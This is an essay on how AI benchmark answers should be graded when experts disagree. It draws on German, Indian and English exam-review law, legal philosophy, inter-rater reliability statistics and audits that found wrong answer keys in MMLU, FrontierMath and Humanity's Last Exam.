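An AI on a benchmark is closer to an exam candidate asking for credit than to a doctor defending his actions in court. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered such candidates in two decisions, which Pernice-Warnke (2014) dates to 17 April 1991: BVerfGE 84, 34, on law exams, and BVerfGE 84, 59, on multiple-choice exams in medicine.

Until then, German courts had mostly left marking to the examiners. But these exams control entry to a profession, and the German constitution protects the freedom to choose one. It also guarantees the right to challenge public authorities in court. Discretion that a court can't fully review is therefore an exception that needs special justification, as Rozek (2023) explains in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht* ("Examination law as applied constitutional law").

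The court gave candidates an *Antwortspielraum*, or answer latitude. Examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines mark legal exams, points out that this latitude protects a candidate's conclusion but doesn't guarantee a particular mark. German law exams are scored from 0 to 18 points. If two candidates reach the same unexpected but defensible conclusion, the examiner could give 13 points to the one who dealt with the main counterargument and 8 to the one who ignored it. Neither should lose points merely because the model solution reached a different conclusion.

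Courts fully review whether an examiner marked a defensible answer as wrong, with the help of experts if necessary. They mostly defer to the examiner's judgment of how persuasive or well organized the answer was, as long as she read the whole script correctly and applied the same standards to everyone.

German law also covers the steps that follow a departure from the standard answer. A follow-on error is a later step that is wrong only because it builds consistently on an earlier decision. Suppose the rubric for our patient gives four points for starting medication, three for naming a suitable drug and two for ordering a blood test to check for side effects. An AI that decides against medication has no reason to do any of these, so a grader who applies the rubric literally takes off all nine points for one decision. Nagl explains that German courts forbid examiners to penalize the same error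 twice in this way, though examiners decide how much a follow-on error still counts. The case for not deducting points for the later steps is even stronger when the first decision was not an error.

The AI gave reasons for its answer, so the answer qualifies for latitude. If the AI had written only "no medication", without an argument, the examiner could fairly have marked it down.

Multiple-choice candidates cannot explain their answers, so the court used a different test in BVerfGE 84, 59. Examiners must accept an option if it matches established medical knowledge that was already in the specialist literature and that candidates could normally have found without special difficulty. Our AI could point to the European guideline, which anyone can read online. MEDI-LEARN, which publishes study guides for medical students in Germany, cites the ruling when it advises students who are one or two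 points short of passing, or of the next grade, to consider an objection.

### Latitude for the key and for the marker

India's Supreme Court started from the opposite presumption in *Kanpur University v. Samir Gupta* (1983). Some applicants to medical colleges in Uttar Pradesh found that the university's published key to a multiple-choice test contradicted their textbooks. The court held that a key is presumed correct unless a candidate clearly shows that it is wrong, meaning that no reasonable body of people well versed in the subject would regard it as correct. A chain of inferences is not enough. The applicants won because the textbooks left no real doubt. In *Ran Vijay Singh v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2018), the court confirmed that the benefit of any doubt goes to the examining authority.

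The Indian rule is close to *Bolam*, except that it protects the person who wrote the key. Our AI would lose under this rule because a reasonable body of American cardiologists supports "start medication", and the AI can't show that they are all wrong. The rule corrects errors in the key but doesn't protect a defensible alternative, because an answer is only an alternative if the key is also defensible.

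A later Indian dispute shows why courts might prefer a strict rule. In 2024, more than two million people took NEET, the national entrance exam for medical schools. A physics question asked candidates to judge two statements, one of which was that atoms of each element are stable and emit their characteristic spectrum. The expected answer was that this statement is false, since the atoms of radioactive elements are not stable. But an old edition of the official school textbook contained almost the same sentence, and the National Testing Agency gave full marks to candidates who had relied on it.

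Other candidates objected that the agency had told everyone to use the current edition. The Supreme Court asked the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi to form a panel of three experts. The panel reported that only one answer was correct, and the court ordered the agency to mark on that basis. More than 400,000 candidates lost the four marks they had received and another mark as the penalty for a wrong answer. The number with perfect scores fell from 61 to 17.

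The agency had treated the old textbook as if it were a second tradition. The students who had learned from it had a good excuse for their answer, but that didn't make the answer sound. No group of physicists holds that all atoms are stable, whereas cardiologists in Paris know the American guideline and disagree with it. A grader who finds a source for an unexpected answer should therefore check whether informed people still defend the position or the source is out of date.

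Under the rules of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, an exam board reviewing a GCSE or A-level mark at a school's request must correct a marking error but must not replace one reasonable mark with another. A marking error is a mark that no one could reasonably have given for that answer under the mark scheme. If the first marker gave an essay 12 out of 20 and the reviewer would have given 14, the mark stays at 12 as long as both marks are reasonable. When Ofqual tightened the rules in 2016, it explained that changing such marks would be unfair to students who had not asked for a review.

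Under this rule, the mark for the AI's answer depends on the mark scheme. If the scheme accepts only "start medication", zero is the correct mark, and the complaint is really about the scheme. If the scheme offers five marks for a justified plan, a zero would be hard to defend, but a marker could justify either three or four.

### The tests compared

| Test | Whose opinion counts | Supporters needed | Are reasons examined? | Burden of proof | "No medication yet" |
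|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bolam* (England, 1957) | Members of the same profession | A responsible body, of any size | Very little | Patient | Passes |
| *Bolitho* (England, 1997) | The same, with the judge as a check | A responsible body | Yes, but courts rarely reject them | Patient | Passes |
| *McCulloch* (UK, 2023) | The profession on options, the court on risks | A responsible body | As in *Bolitho* | Patient | Passes if it discloses the risks |
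| *Jones v. Chidester* (Pennsylvania, 1992) | Respected professionals in the field | A considerable number | Mainly the evidence that the school exists | Doctor | Passes |
| Valuation margin (England) | The court, after hearing valuers | None, if the figure is in range | Rarely, if the figure is in range | Client | Does not apply |
| Answer latitude (Germany, 1991) | The court, with expert help | No set number | Yes, in written answers | Candidate must give specific objections | Not wrong, but points can vary |
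| *Kanpur* (India, 1983) | People well versed in the subject | One reasonable body saves the key | Only to see if the key is plainly wrong | Candidate | Fails |
| Ofqual (England, 2016) | The reviewer, using the mark scheme | None | Yes, against the mark scheme | Original mark stands unless it is an error | Depends on the mark scheme |

The burden of proof can change a score considerably. Suppose an AI matches the key on 800 of 1,000 questions. Reviewers find that 100 of the other 200 answers are plainly wrong and 60 are plainly sound, but they can't decide about the remaining 40. If the key is presumed correct, as in India, those 40 count as wrong and the AI scores 86%. If the AI's answer is presumed correct, they count as right and it scores 90%. The evidence is the same in both cases, so anyone who publishes a score after such a review should say which rule they used or give both figures.

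In the cases about doctors, the burden of proof also depends on who can most easily produce the evidence. A Pennsylvania surgeon who relies on a second school of thought presumably knows who else belongs to it, so the court thought proving it "should not prove burdensome". An AI can likewise easily state its reasons and name a guideline, and it seems fair to expect that much. Once it has done so, the presumption in favor of the key should probably be stronger when a criterion cites a current guideline than when it rests on one physician's opinion.

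### Does a hard question have one right answer?

Most of these tests assume that two opposed answers can both be acceptable. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, argued that this is almost never strictly true in law. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) and *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagined a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and knowledge. Hercules looks for the principles that best fit and morally justify a legal system's past decisions, and applies those principles to the new case. Dworkin thought two answers would hardly ever tie in a developed legal system with thousands of statutes and precedents.

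Dworkin's best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills did not mention murderers, and the judges disagreed. The majority refused him the inheritance on the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that both sides were debating what the law already required, which would make little sense if they believed there was no answer to find. He concluded that disagreement shows that a question is difficult, but not that it has no right answer. He also insisted that "there is no right answer" is a claim that needs its own argument, and not a default when other arguments fail.

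If Dworkin is correct, an answer key can be right even when half the profession rejects it, and calling a departure from it "defensible" only means that we can't tell who is mistaken.

The main reply is that some values can't be ranked on one scale. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Suppose neither seems better to you. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. But many people would still not think it better, which suggests that the careers were never equal and can't be placed on a common scale. John Finnis turned this argument against Dworkin. Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, has to weigh fit with past decisions against moral appeal, and if those two can't be measured on one scale, even unlimited time won't give him a single best answer.

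Our patient's choice has the same structure. He could take a pill every day for decades or accept a slightly higher risk of a stroke. Suppose he understands both options well and prefers neither. If the pill became a little cheaper and he still had no preference, it would be odd to insist that one option had been correct all along.

However, some of the disagreement at 135/85 is about facts rather than values. A large enough trial could show how many strokes a drug prevents in low-risk people. If the benefit were substantial, "no medication yet" might become an error, and if there were almost none, the key might be wrong instead. Dworkin's warning is useful here because a grader who sees experts split should ask what they disagree about before concluding that both are right. If they disagree about facts, the key should carry a date and someone should check it again. If they disagree about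 how much taking a daily pill matters, more data won't help, and the key should accept both answers. In either case, a grader who can't say why the AI's answer is worse doesn't have good grounds for giving it zero.

### Is a test for avoiding liability too low for awarding marks?

Courts use *Bolam* to decide whether a doctor should pay damages. McNair told the jury that a doctor need not have the highest skill, only the ordinary skill of a competent practitioner. If a test gave full marks to every answer at or above that level, an adequate doctor and an excellent one would score the same. Someone choosing between two AI systems for a hospital wants to know which gives better advice, not only which meets the legal standard.

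The German rule deals with much of this problem by separating two decisions: whether an answer is wrong, which depends on whether it is defensible, and how many points it earns, which depends on how good it is. A liability test suits the first decision but helps little with the second. A benchmark that marks every answer right or wrong has to merge the two, and it then seems better to credit an adequate alternative than to treat it like a dangerous mistake. Rubrics can follow the German approach by awarding points for reasoning.

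Liability law is also lenient for reasons that don't apply to marking. Judges defer to doctors partly because judges lack medical training, whereas expert graders know the field they are marking. In *McCulloch*, the Supreme Court worried that a stricter duty would make a doctor's task confusing and could lead to defensive medicine. Marking an AI's answer carries no such risk, so a grader can examine its reasons more closely than a court could under *Bolitho*. *Bolitho* requires only that the reasons not be illogical, but a grader can ask whether they would lead a careful colleague who prefers the keyed answer to accept the alternative as a responsible choice.

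Unlike benchmark scoring, negligence law is also concerned with blame. A rural doctor who has had no chance to read last month's guideline may have a good excuse for following the previous one. An AI may have a similar excuse if its training ended before the guideline changed, but patients who follow its advice still get outdated treatment. A benchmark that measures whether advice is sound should therefore mark the answer wrong, provided the question makes clear which date applies.

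Liability tests are too demanding in one respect, though. *Jones* requires a considerable number of supporters, which makes sense when the alternative is letting a lone surgeon experiment on patients. But an engineer who finds an arithmetic mistake in the model calculation for a beam can be shown to be right even if nobody has agreed with her yet, because anyone can redo the sum. A grader should check an answer directly when that is possible, and accept supporters as a substitute for proof only when the question depends on judgement.

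## How far experts disagree, and how to tell judgement from noise

Suppose five cardiologists grade the AI's answer, "no medication yet", and three pass it while two fail it. The profession may have two sound views about low-risk patients. But the two who failed the answer may also have misread it, or might pass it if they saw it again next month. That would be noise, which is unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. A grader will be too lenient if they treat every split as a legitimate difference of view, and too strict if they treat every split as noise.

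### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the share of pairs of graders who disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas calculate it as D = 2 × passes × fails / (n(n − 1)), where n is the number of graders. If three of five cardiologists pass an answer and two fail it, six of the ten pairs disagree, so D = 2 × 3 × 2 / (5 × 4) = 0.6. A four-to-one split gives 0.4. With only two graders, D is always 0 or 1, so it can't distinguish a profession that is evenly divided from one with a single dissenter.

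Graders sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), qualified teachers marked pupils' short answers right or wrong and agreed 87% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.74. The study reports 0.75, presumably because it used unrounded figures.

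Chance agreement is higher when graders give one mark much more often than the other. HealthBench's physicians judged that an answer met the criterion 77% of the time. Two people who gave marks at random in that proportion would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). The physicians agreed on 77.5%, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. That is half the teachers' kappa, although the physicians' raw agreement is less than ten points lower.

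For marks on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the answers. The closer the ICC is to 1, the less a mark depends on who does the grading.

### One grader and the average of many

Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, collected 80 answers to the same contracts question, five from each of 16 American law schools. Seventeen professors, by Nagl's count, graded the answers on a five-point scale without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of how consistently graders score the same answers, was .58 for a single professor's grades and .96 for the average of all the professors' grades.

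The .96 follows from the .58. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For 17 professors, that is 17 × .58 / (1 + 16 × .58) = .96. Roughly, one professor's grades would correlate at .58 with another's, while the average grades from two panels of 17 similar professors would correlate at .96.

Klein and Hart concluded that the professors agreed closely, while Nagl cites the same study as evidence that law graders often disagree. Nagl's reading fits better for a student whose paper is graded by only one professor. In a German mock exam that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 people graded each script, and the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on the 18-point scale. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, reports a figure of .63 for a single reviewer.

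In mental health, average ratings also look much better than individual ones. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had 15 experts rate simulated counselling sessions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems.

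| Study | Graders | Reliability of one grader | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Hart | 17 law professors | .58 | .96 |
| *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* | 15 counselling experts | .25 | .84 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | .27 | .53 |

A reliable average can still be wrong. The law professors' average grades correlated at .56 with answer length and at .25 with handwriting quality. Longer answers probably contained more law, but handwriting shouldn't matter in a contracts exam. If most of a panel shares a bias, adding more graders makes the average more reliable without removing the bias.

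An average can also hide a real division among experts. Suppose ten American cardiologists each give "no medication yet" 0 out of 10, and ten European cardiologists each give it 10. The average is 5, and another panel with the same mix would produce almost the same average, although no cardiologist thinks the answer deserves a 5. Panel scoring, which gives credit according to how a group of experts answered, can show such a division.

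### What lies behind the disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In each case, physicians decided whether one AI response met one of the 34 consensus criteria. They disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variance in the marks, a measure of how spread out they are, came from each source:

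| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The physicians were about equally strict overall. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual ones lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The 15.8% mainly reflects that some criteria are harder to meet than others, which isn't disagreement. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

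Some of the remaining 81.8% of the variation comes from differences between the responses rather than legitimate differences between doctors. If one response tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, the marks will vary even when two physicians agree perfectly about both. The statistical model had no term for the individual response, so this variation ended up in the remainder.

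A rough calculation suggests that it makes up about a quarter of the remainder. When two physicians disagree, one mark is 1 and the other is 0, so the pair's variance is 0.5. When they agree, the variance is 0. Physicians disagree in 22.5% of cases, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, compared with 0.148 for the whole remainder.

The rest is disagreement, which includes both stable differences of view and each physician's inconsistency. One physician may always fail a response that suggests a home remedy before a clinic visit, because she thinks the delay is risky. Another may fail it on Monday and pass it on Thursday. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data don't show how much each contributes. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the remainder, but they base this on a study of pathologists.

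It was also hard to predict which cases physicians would dispute. Using features such as the wording of the criterion and the length of the response, the best model tested could pick the disputed case out of a pair, one disputed and one not, about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Benchmark makers therefore can't easily screen out disputed cases in advance, and need at least two people to mark each answer if they want to find them. But two graders can't show which view is more common, because any dispute between them is a tie, and 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two.

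### The case that much of the variation is error

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that professionals make many more errors of this kind than they realise. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to medicine. In its example, two men go to a cardiology clinic with the same chest pain. A doctor tells one that he has strained a muscle and sends the other for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries.

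Even when such errors cancel out in an average, the individual judgements are still wrong. If a clinic sends one man for a test he doesn't need and fails to send another who does need it, its overall referral rate may look right, but both patients have received the wrong care. Similarly, an AI's average score can be about right even if many individual answers are marked incorrectly.

Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish several kinds of noise. Level noise is variation in how strict people are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how they react to particular cases. It can be stable, if the person reacts the same way every time, or occasional, if the reaction depends on passing influences such as tiredness.

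There is good evidence that professionals are inconsistent. In a survey that Dlugos and colleagues review, surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 test cases at different times, and at least a fifth of the responses changed in 12 of them. The surgeons agreed with each other more than 95% of the time on eight of nine control cases, so they were not careless about everything. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Noise in Law School Grading* discusses research finding that some law professors' grades correlate better than others' with students' final averages. This suggests that some of the variation between professors is error, although a professor who rewards a real skill that her colleagues ignore would also look like a poor grader by this measure.

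But the argument doesn't show that all disagreement is noise, because the definition covers only *unwanted* variation. A European cardiologist who consistently passes the answer "no medication yet" and an American who consistently fails it would show up in the statistics as stable pattern noise. Borgohain and Mariathas describe their whole remainder as pattern and occasion noise. Whether the variation is unwanted depends on whether both cardiologists have good reasons, and no agreement statistic measures that, so further tests are needed.

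### Does the expert repeat the judgement?

The most direct way to tell judgement from noise is to have graders mark the same answers again after enough time for them to forget their first marks. Suppose two physicians disagree with each other on 22% of answers. If each also reverses her own marks on 22%, they disagree with each other no more than with themselves, and there is no evidence that they hold different views. If each reverses only 5%, most of their disagreement is stable.

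In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists from eight US states interpreted the same 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, which cites the study, they repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and only 53% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Borgohain and Mariathas cite another study in which pathologists' agreement on atypia was 48%. Pathologists therefore agree with their own earlier diagnoses of atypia hardly more often than with other experts, so most of the disagreement between experts could come from each pathologist's own inconsistency.

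Pathologists are much more consistent when the task is precisely defined. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports on 751 pathologists trained to judge whether the share of tumour cells carrying a certain protein reached a cutoff. They repeated their own judgement 95.9% of the time when the cutoff was 1%, and 91.4% when it was 50%. Some of this consistency may come from memory, because they did the second reading on the second day of the course. Even so, the contrast with atypia suggests that unclear categories cause a good deal of inconsistency, and that some of it could be prevented.

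An expert may reverse her own mark because the case is close rather than because she was careless. A cardiologist who finds the arguments for and against medication evenly balanced may pass the answer "no medication yet" in March and fail it in June. Her marks are unreliable, but she is right that the case is close. Her inconsistency makes her vote weak evidence about the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

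Consistency doesn't prove that a judgement is sound either. In the counselling study, an AI evaluator that scored the same sessions three times reached a reliability of up to .96 with itself, but a grader who made the same mistake every time would be just as consistent.

### Do the views form coherent groups?

If disagreement reflects different schools of thought, a grader's marks on one answer should help predict her marks on others. The three cardiologists who passed "no medication yet" should also tend to accept other answers based on the European guideline. If different people make up the majority each time, with no pattern, the disagreement is more likely to be noise.

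The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed in a very regular way. They practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes, then rated the AI's responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. They agreed least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly a response stated the AI's limits, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of .087. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4 for boundaries, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of those a 2.

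This is less striking than it sounds, because C gave 92% of all the responses a 2. But a careless marker would be unlikely to produce such a steady pattern, and interviews showed why C did. C gave high marks only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the response not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions defensible.

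A rubric could deal with most of this disagreement by replacing the single rating with two criteria, one for whether the response says it comes from an AI and one for whether it suggests professional help. A and C would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about how many points each criterion should be worth, but the rubric's makers could see that this was a choice about values and decide it openly.

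Three psychiatrists with three outlooks don't establish three schools of thought, because only one psychiatrist holds each outlook. The researchers would need several psychiatrists who mark like A and several who mark like C. More evidence would be especially useful for responses about suicidal thoughts, where the average deviation between raters was 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD.

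Even a large group whose members agree can be wrong. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. An LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each panel's average was reliable, yet the experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the LLM judge's did, so the two panels were evidently rewarding different things. We might trust the experts more because of what they know about summaries, but not because of their reliability, since both panels were reliable. Similarly, agreement among the doctors who supported withholding penicillin in *Hucks v Cole* didn't show that they were right.

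### Do the reasons survive discussion?

Discussion can reveal whether a disagreement rests on a mistake. If one of the cardiologists failed the AI's answer because she thought the patient had diabetes, a colleague can point to the line in the question that says he has no other illness. But if she failed it because she thinks even a small reduction in stroke risk is worth a daily pill, nothing in the question shows that she is wrong.

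Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, studied how experts settle disagreements about which stage of sleep a recording shows. The study covered 36 experts and 4,543 adjudicated cases, according to the University of Waterloo. Some disagreements persisted after adjudication. The experts' backgrounds, the quality of the data and the clarity of the guidelines all affected whether experts disagreed at first and whether they could resolve the disagreement. Resolving disagreements also significantly changed measurements that matter for treatment, so at least some of the initial disagreements can't have been harmless.

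Clearer instructions can also make experts more likely to agree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Thai bar examiners agreed where the rules gave a definite answer and disagreed where the rules didn't cover the question.

Jafari and colleagues are sceptical about using discussion to settle such splits. Experts who talk for long enough may converge because they want to get along or because one of them is senior, in which case the final marks measure conformity. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people who label events in videos, makes a related point about rising agreement. Labellers who used to place the start of an event a second apart and now place it at the same moment have probably lost only arbitrary variation, but if they no longer disagree about whether the event was normal, they may have lost a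 real difference of view.

Consensus isn't proof, but discussion is still useful if each expert writes down her reasons first and gives her final mark in private. Reviewers can then see why an expert changed her mind. They have good reason to discard her first mark if she had missed a line about other illnesses, for example, but not if she changed it because everyone else passed the answer.

### Does more information remove the split?

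Some splits come from facts that the question leaves out. HealthBench's physicians had separately labelled many of the conversations according to the kind of uncertainty they contained, which allowed Borgohain and Mariathas to compare disagreement rates across 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in dispute |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
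| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or the wording was unclear, while recognised medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Better questions might therefore prevent some disputes, but this is only a correlation, and nobody tested it by adding the missing facts and asking the physicians to mark the responses again. Together, these factors explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it must have other causes.

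The second result is surprising if we expect doctors to disagree most where medicine is uncertain. It may have arisen because the consensus criteria test general behaviour, not the choice of treatment. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that a response admitted the evidence was unclear. The result therefore doesn't show that doctors agree about what to do in ambiguous cases.

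Experts can also disagree about whether they have enough information. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians mark 108 AI responses about patients with a cancer of the upper throat. Pairs of clinicians gave the same mark 84.0% of the time overall. They agreed 77.6% of the time on criteria about whether the AI's final judgement or recommended action was appropriate, but only 69.3% of the time on criteria about whether the AI had correctly judged the patient's current state and whether the evidence was sufficient. Both kinds of criteria used the same four marks, so the number of marks to choose from doesn't explain the difference.

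The test is easy to run with the five cardiologists. The question about the man at 135/85 doesn't state a figure for his ten-year risk of heart disease, so the organisers could add that it is 4% and ask for new marks. If the two who failed "no medication yet" now pass it, they had probably assumed a higher risk, and the question should include the figure. If they still fail it and cite the American guideline, while the other three still pass it and cite the European one, the split looks like a real difference of view, since the missing figure didn't cause it.

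## How often answers marked wrong turn out to be right

Few benchmark makers can have several specialists answer every question, so people who audit an answer key start with the questions where it is most likely to be wrong. They have found faults in anywhere from about 1% of the questions in a test of academic knowledge to 42% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. These figures don't all measure the same thing, and a fault in a question or its key doesn't always mean that the AI's rejected answer was sound.

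### How an audit works

Suppose a medical benchmark contains the question about a patient with a blood pressure of 135/75, and its key reads "elevated" because the key-writer misread "or" as "and". Auditors run several strong AI models on the benchmark and list the questions where the models all give the same answer but it differs from the key. If every model answers "stage 1 hypertension", this question goes on the list. Experts then review it, ideally without knowing which answer came from the key and which from the models. If the key is wrong, the auditors correct it, and if nobody can repair the question, they drop it. Then they mark every model again.

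In *The Shared Word* (2026), which tests models on Dutch word puzzles, the researchers first looked for valid alternatives among the wrong answers of only a few models, then realised that this was unfair to the rest. The models had given 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to read, so the researchers reviewed every remaining answer that had come up at least six times, added the valid ones to the key, and rescored all the models. A valid answer that only one model gave may still count as wrong.

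### Why better models make a key more suspect

Suppose a key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and an AI's mistakes have nothing to do with the key's. If the AI errs on 30% of questions, it correctly answers 35 of the 50 with a wrong key and loses the mark each time. It also gets 285 of the other 950 wrong. The key is at fault in 35 of these 320 mismatches, or 11%. The share rises quickly as the AI improves:

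| AI's error rate | Mismatches where the key is wrong | Mismatches where the AI is wrong | Share where the key is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 | 285 | 11% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 84% |

The table leaves out the few questions on which both the AI and the key are wrong. The key has the same error rate in every row, but a weak model makes so many mistakes that the key's errors account for only a small share of the answers marked wrong. An AI that never erred would score only 95% on this benchmark, so a higher score would be a reason to suspect that it had memorised the key.

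Models' errors are correlated. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which covers questions about images, found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. Agreement among twelve models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent experts.

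For *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), researchers collected eight AI answers to each medical question. When all eight agreed, their answer was still counted as wrong on 13.4% of questions from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, and on 79.0% of those from a much harder set. "Wrong" presumably meant different from the key, so some of these cases may be key errors, but it would be surprising if most of the 79% were.

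A quick check can help before experts get involved. When the researchers showed the models evidence against their shared answer, the models changed it in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it was wrong and in only 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was correct.

### What agreement between models finds and misses

A study from 1 December 2026 shows that the method can work well but leaves a lot out. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

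One of these questions was about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

Yue and Vance could settle 63 of the 69 disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61. In one of the remaining two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, experts chose a third option. When strong models all disagree with the key on factual questions like these, the key is very probably wrong.

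But the method missed most of the known errors. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 of the keys in the comparison. The 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those original keys, so relying on unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60%. Yue and Vance also found 29 wrong keys among questions that the earlier review had not covered. If unanimity catches only 40% of errors there too, roughly 43 more remain undetected.

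Other automatic signals do no better. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several signals based on the probabilities a model gives to each answer option. They flagged only two to four of nine MMLU questions that experts had called flawed.

A unanimity rule misses a wrong key if even one model gives the keyed answer, either because the model made the same mistake as the key-writer or because the key was in its training data. The rule can also miss defensible alternatives. If models split on the cardiology question about the patient at 135/85, as cardiologists do, some will match the key and the question won't be listed.

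Auditors should therefore review a random sample of undisputed answers as well. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a blind expert review of 100 of the 14,274 claims about European cardiology guidelines that an AI checker had accepted. Claims picked at random were still wrong 2.2% of the time, compared with 27.3% for claims that a second AI judge disputed. The higher figure seems to rest on only 11 claims, but disputes are a good place to start looking.

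Checking only the disputed claims would miss most of the errors, though. The researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. The three percentages imply that only about 4% of claims were in dispute, and that these contained about a third of the errors. The rest were in claims the second judge had not questioned. One error, which appeared in two answers, was a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute where the guideline has 170.

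### Very hard questions have the worst keys

A question that takes an expert days to answer also takes days to check. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch reported in June in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that 42% of the problems had errors. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

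Each problem is supposed to have one answer that anyone can check, so these were not differences of professional opinion. If expert mathematicians make this many mistakes in such problems, we shouldn't assume that the key for a difficult legal or medical case is free of them. But the 42% is not the share of rejected answers that were right, because some corrections may have changed a problem's wording without changing its answer, and a model can get a faulty problem wrong too.

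Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level questions across many subjects, has had several audits. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong (cited in Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the exam and published a revised version in *HLE-Verified*. Ansari and colleagues note that scores rose substantially after the corrections.

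Ansari and colleagues ran the most informative of these audits, because they separated faults in the benchmark from faults in the marking. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed questions in their own subfields. They first checked whether the question was well posed and the reference answer correct and, if so, whether the AI's answer was also correct. Of HLE's 202 physics questions, they reviewed the 98 on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had scored zero. The benchmark was at fault in 86, the grader in four, and the model in eight.

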